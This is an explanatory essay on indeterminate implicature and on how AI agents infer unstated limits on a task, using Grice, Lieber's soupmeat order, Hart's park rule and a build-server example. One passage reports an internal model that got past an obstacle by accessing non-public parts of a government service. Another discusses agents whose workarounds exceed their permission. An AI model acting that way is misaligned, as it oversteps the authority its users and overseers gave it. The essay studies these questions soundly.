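# Indeterminate implicature: when an AI agent should ask instead of inferring limits

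## How a request implies limits on the way it is carried out

In the philosophy of language, an implicature is something a speaker means without saying it. Most limits on how to carry out a task are conveyed this way. People who ask a neighbour to water the plants do not add that the water should come from the tap and not from the bottles in the fridge. An implicature is indeterminate when a hearer who reasons well from the words and the circumstances still cannot tell what limit the speaker meant, or whether the speaker meant any. The hearer then does not know whether the speaker would accept some way of carrying out the request.

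The problem has become practical with AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. People give them tasks in ordinary sentences and seldom list what to leave alone, so the agent has to infer it, which is often easy. The standard account of such inferences comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which began as a lecture at Harvard in 1967.

### How a hearer works out what a speaker implies

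A speaker can mean something different from what their sentence means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Alan understands that she will not be going, although she has not said so and her sentence does not mean that.

Grice explained such cases by an assumption that people make about each other. A conversation is normally a joint effort with some purpose that both parties accept, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point. He named this the cooperative principle, and he filled it in with maxims under four headings:

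- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true, which rules out saying what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

These read like rules for exchanging information. Grice admitted that this was too narrow, since people also talk to direct what others do, and he gave parallels from shared work. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and a cook still mixing the ingredients does not yet need an oven cloth. The cook also expects the helper to make clear what he is contributing and to work at a reasonable pace. The parallels carry over well to an AI agent, which contributes more work than talk.

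Grice used the maxims to define conversational implicature. A speaker who says one thing conversationally implicates a second thing if three conditions hold. The hearer can presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle. The remark fits that presumption only if the speaker believes the second thing. And the speaker thinks the hearer can see this.

Grice's example of a stranded driver shows how a hearer can work out what is implied. The driver tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the reply says only where a garage is. The driver has no reason to think the passer-by is being unhelpful, but the reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell. The passer-by can expect the driver to realise this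 and has done nothing to discourage the conclusion, so he has implied that the driver can probably get petrol there. To work this out, the driver needs the ordinary meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the situation, some general knowledge about garages, and the assumption that all of this is available to both men. Few hearers go through these steps consciously, and Grice required only that an argument of this kind could replace the hearer's intuition.

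What a speaker implies depends a good deal on the situation. *Implicature* (Simons 2009), a survey of the theory, describes a man who answers a question about the day's weather by advising the questioner to bring an umbrella, which implies that it will probably rain. If two people are trying to knock a ball out of a tree, the same advice implies nothing about the weather. A hearer who knows the words but not the situation can therefore miss what the speaker meant.

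A speaker can also cancel an implicature. In the version of the petrol example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the passer-by adds that he doesn't know whether the station is open. This removes the suggestion that it is open without contradicting what he said. He could not take back the statement that there is a station in the same way. Circumstances can cancel an implicature too. People normally infer from "some athletes smoke" that not all of them do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the inference lapses when the speaker obviously doesn't know any further facts.

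A few objections to Grice's theory bear on requests. His term "implicature" covers only statements, so applying it to requests extends it. The extension seems modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two kinds of case as similar in many important ways. Critics also point out that speakers are often adversaries, as in a courtroom, where presuming cooperation would be foolish. This objection has less force when one party has asked the other for help and both are working toward the same result.

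The overgeneration objection is harder to set aside. When someone says "some athletes smoke", hearers supposedly conclude that not all athletes do, because a cooperative speaker who believed that all did would have made that stronger statement. But "several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "some athletes smoke", and nobody concludes that the speaker means to deny it. The same pattern of argument therefore also produces implicatures that nobody recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to show that the pattern is an unreliable method of inference. For anyone acting on a request, a neat argument for an implied limit is thus some evidence that the requester meant it, but far from proof. The evidence is much better when custom and shared experience support the same limit.

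### The servant and the soupmeat

A much older example relies mostly on custom and shared experience. Francis Lieber, a jurist, published *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* in 1839 as a guide to interpreting laws and other texts. He defined the true meaning of a sign as what the people who used it wished to express. To show that even the simplest order needs interpretation before anyone can follow it, he imagined a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat".

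Lieber counted eight things that the servant has to infer:

1. He should go now, or as soon as his other work allows; if the order comes in the evening, he should go the next day at the usual hour.
2. The money is for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the kind of meat that this household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best meat he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or to a convenient stall, and not somewhere needlessly far away.
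6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should bring the meat home in good faith, with nothing unpleasant or harmful added.
8. The meat is for the family and not for himself.

Some of these limits follow from the purpose of the order. Money given with an instruction to buy something is relevant only as payment. Others require knowledge that can't be inferred from the words. A servant on his first morning could work out that the money was not a gift, but he could not know which cut the family likes in its soup. The limits also leave him some choice, since he can go to either the usual butcher or a convenient stall. The housekeeper can cancel any limit without affecting the others, as when she cancels the sixth by saying "keep the change".

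Lieber argued that saying all this would not have let her exclude every misunderstanding, because the eight specifications would have needed new ones, such as what a fair price is and how far is needlessly far. He recalled nursery stories about a pedant so anxious to be perfectly clear that he never manages to ask for the most ordinary thing, and dies of hunger. At some point, he thought, every speaker has to rely on the hearer's common sense and good faith. This is a convincing argument that no list of limits can be complete, but one more item can still be worth saying. A housekeeper with a servant on his first morning would do well to mention the cut.

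The soupmeat order is among the easiest cases of this kind. The errand is routine, the servant has watched the household make soup, and the housekeeper could have answered any of the eight questions immediately.

### AI agents and what they know of the household

An AI agent is in a different position from the servant, for reasons that have to do with how people build these systems. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot delete a file. The software around the model that makes such actions possible is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, a paper on designing this software, describes it as the system that determines, among other things, *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026)

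 notes, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when it may stop. The two work together in a loop, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sets out. The harness feeds the model the current state of the task, looks in the model's output for a call to a tool, runs the tool and returns the result, and repeats this until the task counts as complete. The agent is the model and the harness together. For Claude Code, the coding tool of the AI company Anthropic, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports the division from the official documentation: Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

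A harness usually contains some limits. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, it can set which commands need a person's approval and which directories the agent may write to. These settings are much less specific than what a requester wants. For example, permission to delete files in a directory covers the files the requester wants to keep as well as the ones they want deleted.

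The remaining limits have to come from the request and its context. People keep requests short because writing out every limit would require much of the thinking they hoped to delegate, and because they cannot list limits on things they do not know the agent will find. Lieber's housekeeper could be brief because her servant knew the house. An agent knows a requester's habits only from the evidence that the harness gives the model, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The requester may assume background knowledge that the agent lacks.

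### The build server

Suppose a user looks after a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished software. Its disk is filling up, so she tells an AI agent to "get the build server below 80% disk use before tonight's release". The agent has permission to delete files on the machine. It clears old caches, which are stored intermediate results that the server can produce again, but the disk is still more than 80% full. Then it finds a large folder of outputs from experiments the user ran long ago. She has forgotten that the folder exists. Deleting it would bring the disk below the target, but nothing in the folder indicates whether she still needs the contents.

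She would have had no reason to mention the release unless the free space was meant to help it, so the agent should finish in time and should not remove anything the release depends on. She also wants real free space, so changing the monitoring software to display a lower figure would be like handing a cook a trick rubber spoon, one of Grice's examples. She asked only for usage below 80%, so the agent has no reason to empty the disk. The request also implies permission to remove something from the disk, because usage cannot fall otherwise, and old caches are the most obvious candidate. She could have cancelled the permission to remove them by adding that the caches should stay because they take hours to rebuild.

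The same reasoning does not settle what the agent should do with the folder. To find an implicature, the agent would need something that the user must believe for her request to make sense, but the request makes equal sense whether she would be glad or horrified to lose the old outputs. The deadline suggests that she cares more about space tonight than about old files, but people who ask for a tidy server do not usually expect to lose their own results. The second argument may well be stronger, but it rests on what users in general expect, not on anything this user conveyed. She did not have the folder in mind when she chose her words. This is an indeterminate implicature, a possibility that Grice allowed for at the end of his paper.

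The folder belongs to the user, so the question concerns only limits that depend on the user's wishes, not those imposed by law or other people's rights.

The agent can now respond in three ways. It can ask the user before it touches the folder. It can take a cautious default, such as leaving the folder alone and looking for space elsewhere. Or it can choose one interpretation of the request, act on it, and tell her afterwards what it assumed and did.

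## An intention left unsaid and an intention never formed

The agent on the build server does not know whether the user wants to keep the old outputs. She may have a view that the agent can't see, or she may never have formed one. Looking through her old messages or the way she organises her files can reveal her intention only if she has formed one, so what the agent should do about the folder depends partly on her state of mind.

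### Three states a requester can be in

A requester has an unstated intention about a means when she already has a view on whether it is acceptable but has not told the agent. Suppose the user remembers the folder, and last week she told a colleague that she was keeping it until their paper came out. She did not mention this in the request because it never occurred to her that the agent would look there. The agent's only problem is that it does not know her view on whether it may delete the folder.

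A requester has a merely hypothetical intention when she holds no view but would give a firm and predictable answer if asked. Suppose the folder holds the only copy of the results behind a paper the user will submit next month, but she has forgotten it exists. She has not decided to keep it, yet any colleague who knew about the paper could predict that she would want to, and she would say so however they worded the question. If the folder were an exact duplicate of one in her archive, she would firmly favour deleting it.

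The matter is unsettled when she has no view and would have no firm answer if asked. Suppose the outputs took three weeks of computing time to produce, nobody has opened them for two years, and they would be useful only if she returned to a project she has half abandoned. If someone told her about the folder, she would have to think, and she might ask whether there was anywhere else to put it. Her answer would depend on whether she is going back to the project, which she has not decided, so nobody, including her, could predict it with much confidence.

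One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what she could truthfully say if the agent deleted the folder. If she had been keeping it for the paper with her colleague, she could say the agent acted against her wishes. If she had forgotten that it held the only copy of her results, she could say she would never have agreed. If the matter was unsettled, she might be just as upset, but the most she could say is that the decision was hers to make.

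The agent may find the same large folder, old dates and no note whether the user left her intention unsaid or never formed one. The agent's confidence is separate from how settled the user is. If it has read a draft of the paper, it can be nearly certain about a question she has never considered. It can also be quite unsure about one she has already decided, because it hasn't seen last week's messages.

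There is no sharp line between an intention left unsaid and one never formed. Intentions can be more or less firm, and a two-year-old label reading "keep for the follow-up" records an intention that she may or may not still have. Still, most cases that matter in practice seem to fall clearly on one side or the other.

### Can a request imply something that the requester never considered?

There is a simple argument that it cannot:

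1. Whatever a request implies about the means, the requester means.
2. To mean something, a person must intend to communicate it.
3. The requester had no intention about this means.
4. So the request implies nothing about it.

Someone with no view about the old outputs can hardly intend to communicate one, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. An agent would then waste its effort by studying the wording of the request for clues about the folder. The argument does not apply when the requester has a view but leaves it unstated. Even then, having a view is not enough for an implicature, since a person can hold one and give no sign of it.

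The link between implicature and intention comes from Grice, or from a common reading of him. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, says roughly that, for Grice, a speaker means something if she intends the hearer to believe it, or to believe that she believes it, partly by recognising this very intention. If implicature is a kind of meaning, it needs such an intention too. But Grice sometimes set a weaker condition. His pattern for working out an implicature ends with the hearer concluding that the speaker intends him to think something, "or is at least willing to allow me to think" it. The weaker condition makes little difference in the case of the folder, because a user who has forgotten it is willing to let the agent draw conclusions about it only in the sense that she has done nothing to prevent them.

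On other accounts, a speaker can imply something she does not mean. The philosopher Jennifer Saul reads Grice as describing what a speaker makes available to her audience, whether or not she means it. In one of Saul's examples, retold by Kasmirli, a professor writes a reference for Roland, a weak philosopher whom she likes and wants to help. The letter is long and detailed but contains no judgement of his ability. A careful reader can make sense of the omission only by supposing that she thinks Roland is a weak philosopher, so the letter implies this. But she does not mean it. She hopes the committee will read quickly and come away with a good impression.

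Kasmirli adds a more innocent case. Rita takes a phone call about Omar, a former student who has applied for a job. She thinks he is an excellent philosopher, but she is so eager to describe his kindness and charity work that she forgets to mention his philosophy. The caller takes this to mean that Omar is no good at it and rejects him. Kasmirli thinks Rita's words did imply this, and that Rita may be responsible because she neglected to consider how they would come across. On Kasmirli's account, an utterance implies whatever a typical audience would take the speaker to mean beyond the literal words, but the speaker implies it only if she also means it. Bart Geurts (2019), in *Communication as commitment sharing*, moves further from Grice by explaining communication through the commitments people make to each other instead of the intentions they convey. On that view too, a speaker can be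 committed to more than she had in mind.

Requesters can make Rita's mistake. Suppose the agent asks the user where it could free up some disk space, and she replies that she hasn't opened the experiments directory in years, thinking only about how long ago that work was. Almost anyone would take her reply as permission to delete files from the directory. If Saul, Geurts and Kasmirli are right, the reply implies this permission even though she never formed an intention to give it, and the simple argument fails as a general claim.

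It still gives the right result for the original request. Kasmirli's typical audience can be one that knows the speaker well. But even if the user's closest colleagues heard that she wants the server below 80% before tonight's release, they would not take her to be expressing a view about old outputs. Her request makes no such view available, so on these accounts too it implies nothing about old outputs.

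These accounts are best at explaining who is to blame for a misunderstanding. Saul imagines a committee that skims a reference and misses what it plainly implies. The professor who wrote it can fairly reply that she made her meaning available and that the committee could have worked it out. An agent that deleted the experiments after the user's musing reply would have a similar defence, but the files would still be gone. So an agent that wants to do what the user wants, and not just avoid blame, has reason to consider whether the user meant what a reasonable hearer would take her to mean.

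### Games with dice

The remaining premise is that the requester had no intention about the means in question. People can exclude things they have never thought of, so this premise may be false even when she has forgotten that the folder exists. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an example in a marginal note near section 70 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2014). Someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects that he did not mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether this person must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when he gave the order. He leaves the question open, but he clearly expects the answer to be no.

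Two things could explain why the order excluded dice. The speaker may have had a more general intention, such as that the game should be suitable for children, which ruled out gambling without his thinking about it separately. Or he may have had no intention that broad, and when he objected he was saying what he would have said if asked beforehand. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, and an agent seldom needs to know. Either way, his answer was settled before anyone asked, and anyone familiar with children and gambling could have predicted it.

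The example shows that "she never thought of it" is too weak a premise for the simple argument, which also requires that the requester had no general intention covering the means. The build server's user may never have heard of the certificate file that the release process uses to sign finished software, but she wants tonight's release to go well, and that intention rules out damaging the file. An agent that inferred from her silence, or even from her ignorance, that it could do whatever it liked would make the same mistake as the man with the dice.

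General intentions also leave some cases undecided. Suppose Wittgenstein had taught the children poker and had them play for matchsticks. Some parents would laugh and some would object, but many would need a moment to decide what they thought. The intention that the game should suit children does not settle the matter for these undecided parents, because they have not decided whether poker for matchsticks is suitable. Similarly, the user has a general wish to have a working server and keep what is valuable, but the agent cannot infer from this whether the outputs in the folder of half-abandoned experiments are valuable.

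### When the speaker's meaning is itself loose

So far the requester has either meant something definite or meant nothing on the point. In cases in between, a speaker clearly means something, but no single statement captures it. Grice discussed these cases at the end of his paper. Sometimes several explanations would each make a remark cooperative, and the list of them may be open. Grice concluded that the speaker then implies a disjunction (at least one of the explanations is true), and that the implicature is indeterminate if the list is open.

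His opening example fits this. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark could mean that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, that his colleagues are treacherous, or something similar.

The disjunction is a poor description of what such speakers mean. In Kasmirli's example, Finn answers a question about how he is feeling by saying that he needs to find Suleiman again. Suleiman, a man he met on holiday, is good company, a skilled masseur and a good cook, and he makes herbal teas for headaches. Finn might be bored, sore or hungry, or he might have a headache. He is very unlikely to mean that at least one of these is true. He knows which it is, and a cooperative speaker who knew would not hide it in a list. Finn has an unstated intention, and his colleague can discover it by asking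 why Suleiman would help.

A disjunction is also little help to an agent that has to act. Lieber's servant could choose between butcher and stall because both were allowed. It is true that the user either would or would not accept the folder's deletion, but the agent can't tell from this whether it may delete the folder.

The philosopher Wayne Davis raises a broader objection, that Grice's principles rarely single out one implicature. Grice counted a belief as implied only if the speaker had to hold it for the remark to be cooperative, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are normally many ways to be cooperative. A person who says "I ate some of the cookies" could properly mean that she did not eat them all, that she doesn't know whether she did, or, as an understatement, that she ate every one. Each would be a reasonable contribution, so cooperation doesn't require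 any particular one. Kasmirli adds that a hearer can always suppose the speaker has some cooperative point in mind without identifying it, so the hearer never has to attribute a specific belief to her.

One proposed repair is to ask only what the speaker is likely to believe. Davis replies that an implicature can exist even when the evidence does not make it more likely than the alternatives. This seems right about what implicatures are, since Finn can mean that he is bored no matter how little evidence his colleague has. It matters less to an agent, which has to act on evidence anyway. Still, the objection gives an agent another reason to check how many other readings would make a request equally sensible.

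Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson gave a more useful account of loose meaning in *Relevance* (1986), in which implicatures vary in strength. In their example, Peter asks Mary whether she would drive a Mercedes, and she answers that she wouldn't drive any expensive car. She strongly implies that she would not drive a Mercedes, because otherwise she would not have answered his question. Peter might also conclude that she would not drive a Rolls-Royce, that she disapproves of displays of wealth, or that she would not enjoy a luxury cruise. Her answer encourages him to think along these lines without committing her to any one of them. Such implicatures are weak, and the weaker they are, the more responsibility the hearer takes for them. Sperber and Wilson saw no clear point at which the speaker's meaning ends and the hearer's own conclusions begin.

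In these terms, the build server's user strongly implies that the agent may delete something, and at most weakly implies that having space tonight matters more to her than keeping old files. The conclusion that the experiments can be deleted is the agent's own. The agent can draw it, but should not tell her afterwards that she had asked for them to be deleted.

Ray Buchanan argued in *A Puzzle about Meaning and Communication* (2010) that looseness affects even ordinary statements. Chet and Tim are getting ready for a party, and Chet says that every beer is in the bucket. He obviously doesn't mean every beer in the world. *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions* (Hodgson, 2018) lists six statements he might have in mind. One is that every beer they bought at the bodega is in the bucket in the backyard, and another is that every beer for their guests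 is in the bucket filled with ice.

Tim understands Chet without settling on any one of the six statements, although many philosophers hold that understanding a speaker requires grasping the one statement he means. Chet could not reasonably intend Tim to settle on one, since he has given him no way to pick it out and would not care which it was. Buchanan concluded that a speaker in such cases means only a general type of statement. Hodgson accepts the problem but holds that Chet means all of the statements on the list, and that Tim understands him if he grasps at least one.

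Whichever solution is better, the puzzle helps to distinguish a choice that someone has not settled from one that she is indifferent to. Chet has not chosen among the six statements because the choice makes no difference, since Tim knows from any of them that the beer is ready. Lieber's housekeeper is also indifferent between butcher and stall, and a servant who came back to ask which she preferred would be wasting her time. But the build server's user has not chosen between keeping and losing the outputs because she has not faced the choice, and she might care about it a great deal. An agent that finds no preference in the request should therefore not assume that the requester would have none if asked.

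### What the requester would have said

If the requester formed no intention on the point, a natural fallback is to do what she would have wanted. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10) that lawgivers have to write in general terms that will not fit every case. When a case does not fit, he thought, it is right to correct the omission by deciding as the lawgiver would have if he had been present and known of it.

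American lawyers know a modern version as imaginative reconstruction. In *Statutory Interpretation* (1983), the judge Richard Posner recommended that judges try to put themselves in the place of the legislators who passed a statute and imagine how they would have wanted it applied to the case. John Chipman Gray had already described the need for this in *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909). He argued that the hard problems of interpretation mostly arise when the legislature had no meaning on the point because the question never occurred to it. Judges then have to guess what it would have intended, he said, even if they describe this as finding out what it did intend.

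Reconstruction works well when the requester has a firm hypothetical intention. An agent that has read the draft of the user's paper can correctly infer what she would say about deleting the only copy of the results, without pretending that she had already thought about it.

When she has not settled a matter, "what she would have said" depends on how one imagines the conversation. She may well say the folder can go if she is told only that nobody has opened it for two years, but keep it if she is told only about the three weeks of computing time. It would be fairer to tell her everything relevant, but then she has to weigh the facts against each other, and the result depends on a decision about the old project that she has not made. She might also answer one way on a quiet morning and another way an hour before the release with the disk nearly full.

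Her answer would depend on the exact question and when it was asked. Even if there is a fact about what she would say in each case, her state of mind does not make one of those answers the real one. The problem is worse for legislatures, since their members would often have disagreed with each other. In these cases, whoever reconstructs the conversation chooses which version to imagine, and can easily choose the answer in doing so.

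An agent can still forecast what the user would decide. It might reasonably estimate a 70% chance that she would keep the outputs, and that estimate can be a good reason for caution. But she has not made the decision yet, so if the agent acts on its forecast without asking her, it makes the decision for her, even if it guessed correctly.

### What a question does

Psychologists have found that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provided some of the earliest evidence in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The risky bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of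 $3.94.

Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and separately put a price on each bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet should give it the higher price, but many people chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the risky one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the amount of money. The two researchers later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

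Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people in such situations construct a preference as they answer, rather than looking up one they already have, and that the form of the question affects the result. The experiments do not show that all preferences are like this. The bets were so close in value that it mattered little which one a person preferred, and nobody needs to construct a preference for keeping the only copy of their results. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people construct preferences mainly when the options are unfamiliar or their aims conflict. Both conditions hold for the folder, because the user has forgotten it and has to weigh space tonight against possible work later.

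The effect of asking therefore depends on the user's state of mind. If she has an unstated intention about the folder, she can simply report it by saying that she is keeping the files for the paper, and the wording of the question hardly matters. If she has only a firm hypothetical intention, she has to think about the folder for the first time, but her answer is still easy to predict. If the matter is unsettled, the question prompts her to make a decision, and the agent can influence it without meaning to. She is more likely to say yes to "Can I delete 200 GB of stale experiment files?" than to "Should I permanently erase three weeks of your results?" The agent should give her what she needs to decide, such as the age of the files, what it would take to reproduce them and whether they could be stored elsewhere. It should also expect that she may want time to decide or change her mind when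 she learns more.

Technical definitions can obscure this difference. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a check on an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. The paper defines a request as underspecified when its wording and context do not provide enough information to determine "the intended action sequence" uniquely. This definition presupposes that the user intended some sequence of actions, so it fits unstated intentions well and perhaps firm hypothetical ones too. If the matter is unsettled, there is no intended sequence for the agent to identify, and more context about the user will not supply one until she decides.

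In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue tickets. The user may have had a plan for the requests that she didn't state, or she may not have thought about them yet. They say the agent should have shown her the pending requests and asked what to do with them, which is good advice in either case. But a test that graded the agent's action against her true intention would have a correct answer only if she had a plan.

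## New situations, vague rules and conflicting cues

Requesters seldom leave a matter unsettled on purpose. Usually the agent has come across something they did not know about, or they wrote a general rule without thinking of this case, or they gave two instructions without noticing that they could conflict. The requester may still have a firm answer, so the agent can look for evidence of one first. Where it should look depends on how the doubt arose.

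### What the agent finds on the way

In one kind of new situation, the agent discovers an option or obstacle that the requester did not have in mind, such as the user's forgotten folder. Suppose the agent leaves the folder alone and finds that a single command would enlarge the server's disk, which is rented from a cloud provider. Disk use would immediately fall below 80%, there would be room for the release, and nobody would lose any files. But the larger disk would add $40 to the monthly bill, and the provider does not let customers shrink a disk. The user does not know that the agent's permissions allow it to enlarge the disk.

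Enlarging the disk fits her words and her purpose. But she sounds as if she is asking to have something cleared out, and people who ask for that do not normally expect a recurring charge. She would hardly object to $1 a month but would certainly object to $1,000. At $40, with the release a few hours away, she might have to think about it.

Long tasks produce more discoveries like this, partly because they have more steps. If each step had a 1% chance of turning up something the requester had not foreseen, the chance of at least one surprise in *n* steps would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten steps and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, and real steps are not independent. Later steps are also harder to foresee than early ones because they depend on what the agent found earlier. The situation also changes as the agent works. A colleague may start using a file, or the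 agent's own changes may create a problem nobody anticipated.

Obstacles are more dangerous than options, since a stuck agent can finish only by finding a workaround. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but use workarounds that exceed the authority they received for the original task. OpenAI disclosed such a case in September 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, one of its internal models was researching public statistics, had trouble finding them, and then accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service. The obstacle was new, but there was little doubt that the model lacked permission, because a request for public statistics doesn't authorize access to the closed parts of someone else's system.

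Soto proposes that the surrounding system, not the agent, decide whether to permit a new action when the task changes materially. This makes sense as protection against an agent that stretches its permissions to get the job done. It helps less with an unsettled matter, because the system has no more information than the agent about the user's view of a $40 charge, so someone would still have to ask her.

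Before concluding that she has no firm answer, the agent should check whether the option is new to her. The server's command history may show that she has enlarged the disk before, or a note in the configuration may say that she keeps it small to save money. The agent should also check whether one of her general intentions covers the case, as the wish for a suitable game covered gambling with dice. A monthly spending limit would help, but it would show only that she tolerates bills of that size, not that she wants this expense. If the agent finds no such evidence, it has fairly good grounds for treating the matter as unsettled.

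### No vehicles in the park

Requesters also try to settle cases in advance by writing rules. Suppose the standing instructions on the build server include the line "Never delete release files". This clearly protects the version that customers are using, but not a cache. Then the agent finds the files of a release candidate, a nearly finished version that the team abandoned in the spring and never shipped. It is not obvious whether these count as release files.

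The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that words for things in the world always leave room for such cases, a feature he called open texture. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* quotes his reason, that nobody can completely foresee the conditions in which people will use a term. One of Waismann's far-fetched examples is a creature that looks and purrs like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. People have no trouble with the word "cat", but they have never decided what to call such a creature. Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by giving more exact rules. Open texture is only the possibility of vagueness, and it remains however exact the rules become, because they may not cover the next unexpected case.

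Ben-Yami, who traces the idea to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. An agent has to separate them because the team may use "release files" in an exact sense the agent has not learned, or the team may never have decided whether abandoned candidates count.

The best-known example of a rule with unclear limits comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. He thought it plainly applied to cars but was unsure about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sums up Hart's conclusion that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. Lawyers have since added more uncertain cases, such as the ambulance, stroller and wheelchair mentioned in *No Vehicles in the Park*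 (1999).

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, challenged Hart's idea of a core in *Positivism and fidelity to law* (1958). He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is as much a vehicle as any car, but a rule against traffic does not seem aimed at monuments. Fuller concluded that readers look for the objectives of a whole provision, not the standard meanings of its individual words. On his view, the ordinary car seems easy only because everyone immediately sees what the rule is for.

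Hart insisted on a core because, as Fuller reported it, he believed that if words had no standard instances that stayed the same across contexts, effective communication would break down and nobody could make rules with authority. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discussed open texture and added a point about purposes. The people who made the park rule wanted peace and quiet enough to exclude cars. But until a child turned up with an electric toy car, they had not considered whether to give up a little of that peace for the child's pleasure. Whoever decides the case has to choose between the two, which makes the original aim more definite. In the introduction to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), Hart accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that its words leave open, and can show that a word has an unusual meaning there.

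Legal theorists still disagree about whether Hart or Fuller was right. Most seem to think Hart was. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, was sure of this before reading Schauer's essay but sided with Fuller by the end of it.

For an agent, the two positions are useful in different cases. Suppose it just copied a release file to test a compression tool. The copy is literally a release file, but deleting it wouldn't do anything the rule was meant to prevent, so Fuller's argument applies. The abandoned candidate is more like Hart's toy car. The team wanted to protect what customers depend on, and perhaps also to keep a record of past versions. If nobody has decided whether that record should include versions that never shipped, the agent can't work out the answer from the rule's purpose.

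Relying too readily on a rule's purpose is also risky. People write rules for agents partly so that they don't have to trust the agent's judgement, and an agent that sets aside clear wording whenever it thinks it knows the purpose will sometimes be mistaken. It should require much stronger evidence to delete a file that the wording plainly protects than to spare one that the rule doesn't mention.

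Some of that evidence may be easy to get. The history of the instruction file may show that a colleague added the line the day after someone deleted an installer that customers were still downloading. Records of past clean-ups may show that the team always removes abandoned candidates. If instead the team has kept some and deleted others with no visible pattern, it probably has no settled practice.

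### How far readings of one rule diverge

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI systems disagree about written rules. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and reworded them as plain requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open-source language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

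For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required responses to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other required them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures overstate how ambiguous the rules are, because one dissenting model out of five counts as disagreement. If each model independently gave the wrong yes-or-no answer 10% of the time on a perfectly clear rule, at least one would still disagree with the rest in about 41% of conversations. Mistakes could therefore account for a good part of the disagreement on many of the 20 rules. They are a poor explanation for the two worst, since each model would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time to produce 85% disagreement.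 The rules are also much more abstract than "Never delete release files", and judging a chatbot's answer is different from deciding whether to act. So the study is good evidence that capable readers can disagree widely about the same text, but it doesn't estimate how often agents encounter such rules.

He and colleagues also used a finer measure, Shannon entropy, which reflects how evenly the judges split. If *p* is the share of judges who give an answer, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible answers. With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

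They used it to test two ways of reducing disagreement, both borrowed from law. The first was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 instructions that included one to read narrowly, by the text, and one to read broadly, by the purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, and over 5,000 conversations, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models received no such instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about the rule on minimising unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

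Without instructions, all five models leaned toward broad readings on average. This is cautious when the rule is a prohibition, because the agent holds back more often, but an agent that reads a permission broadly may do more than the requester meant to allow.

The second method, rewriting the rules, worked very well. The entropy for the rule about minimising overall threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033 with the new wording, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Here, though, the judges were a single model following each of the 12 instructions in turn, so the result may not carry over to different models.

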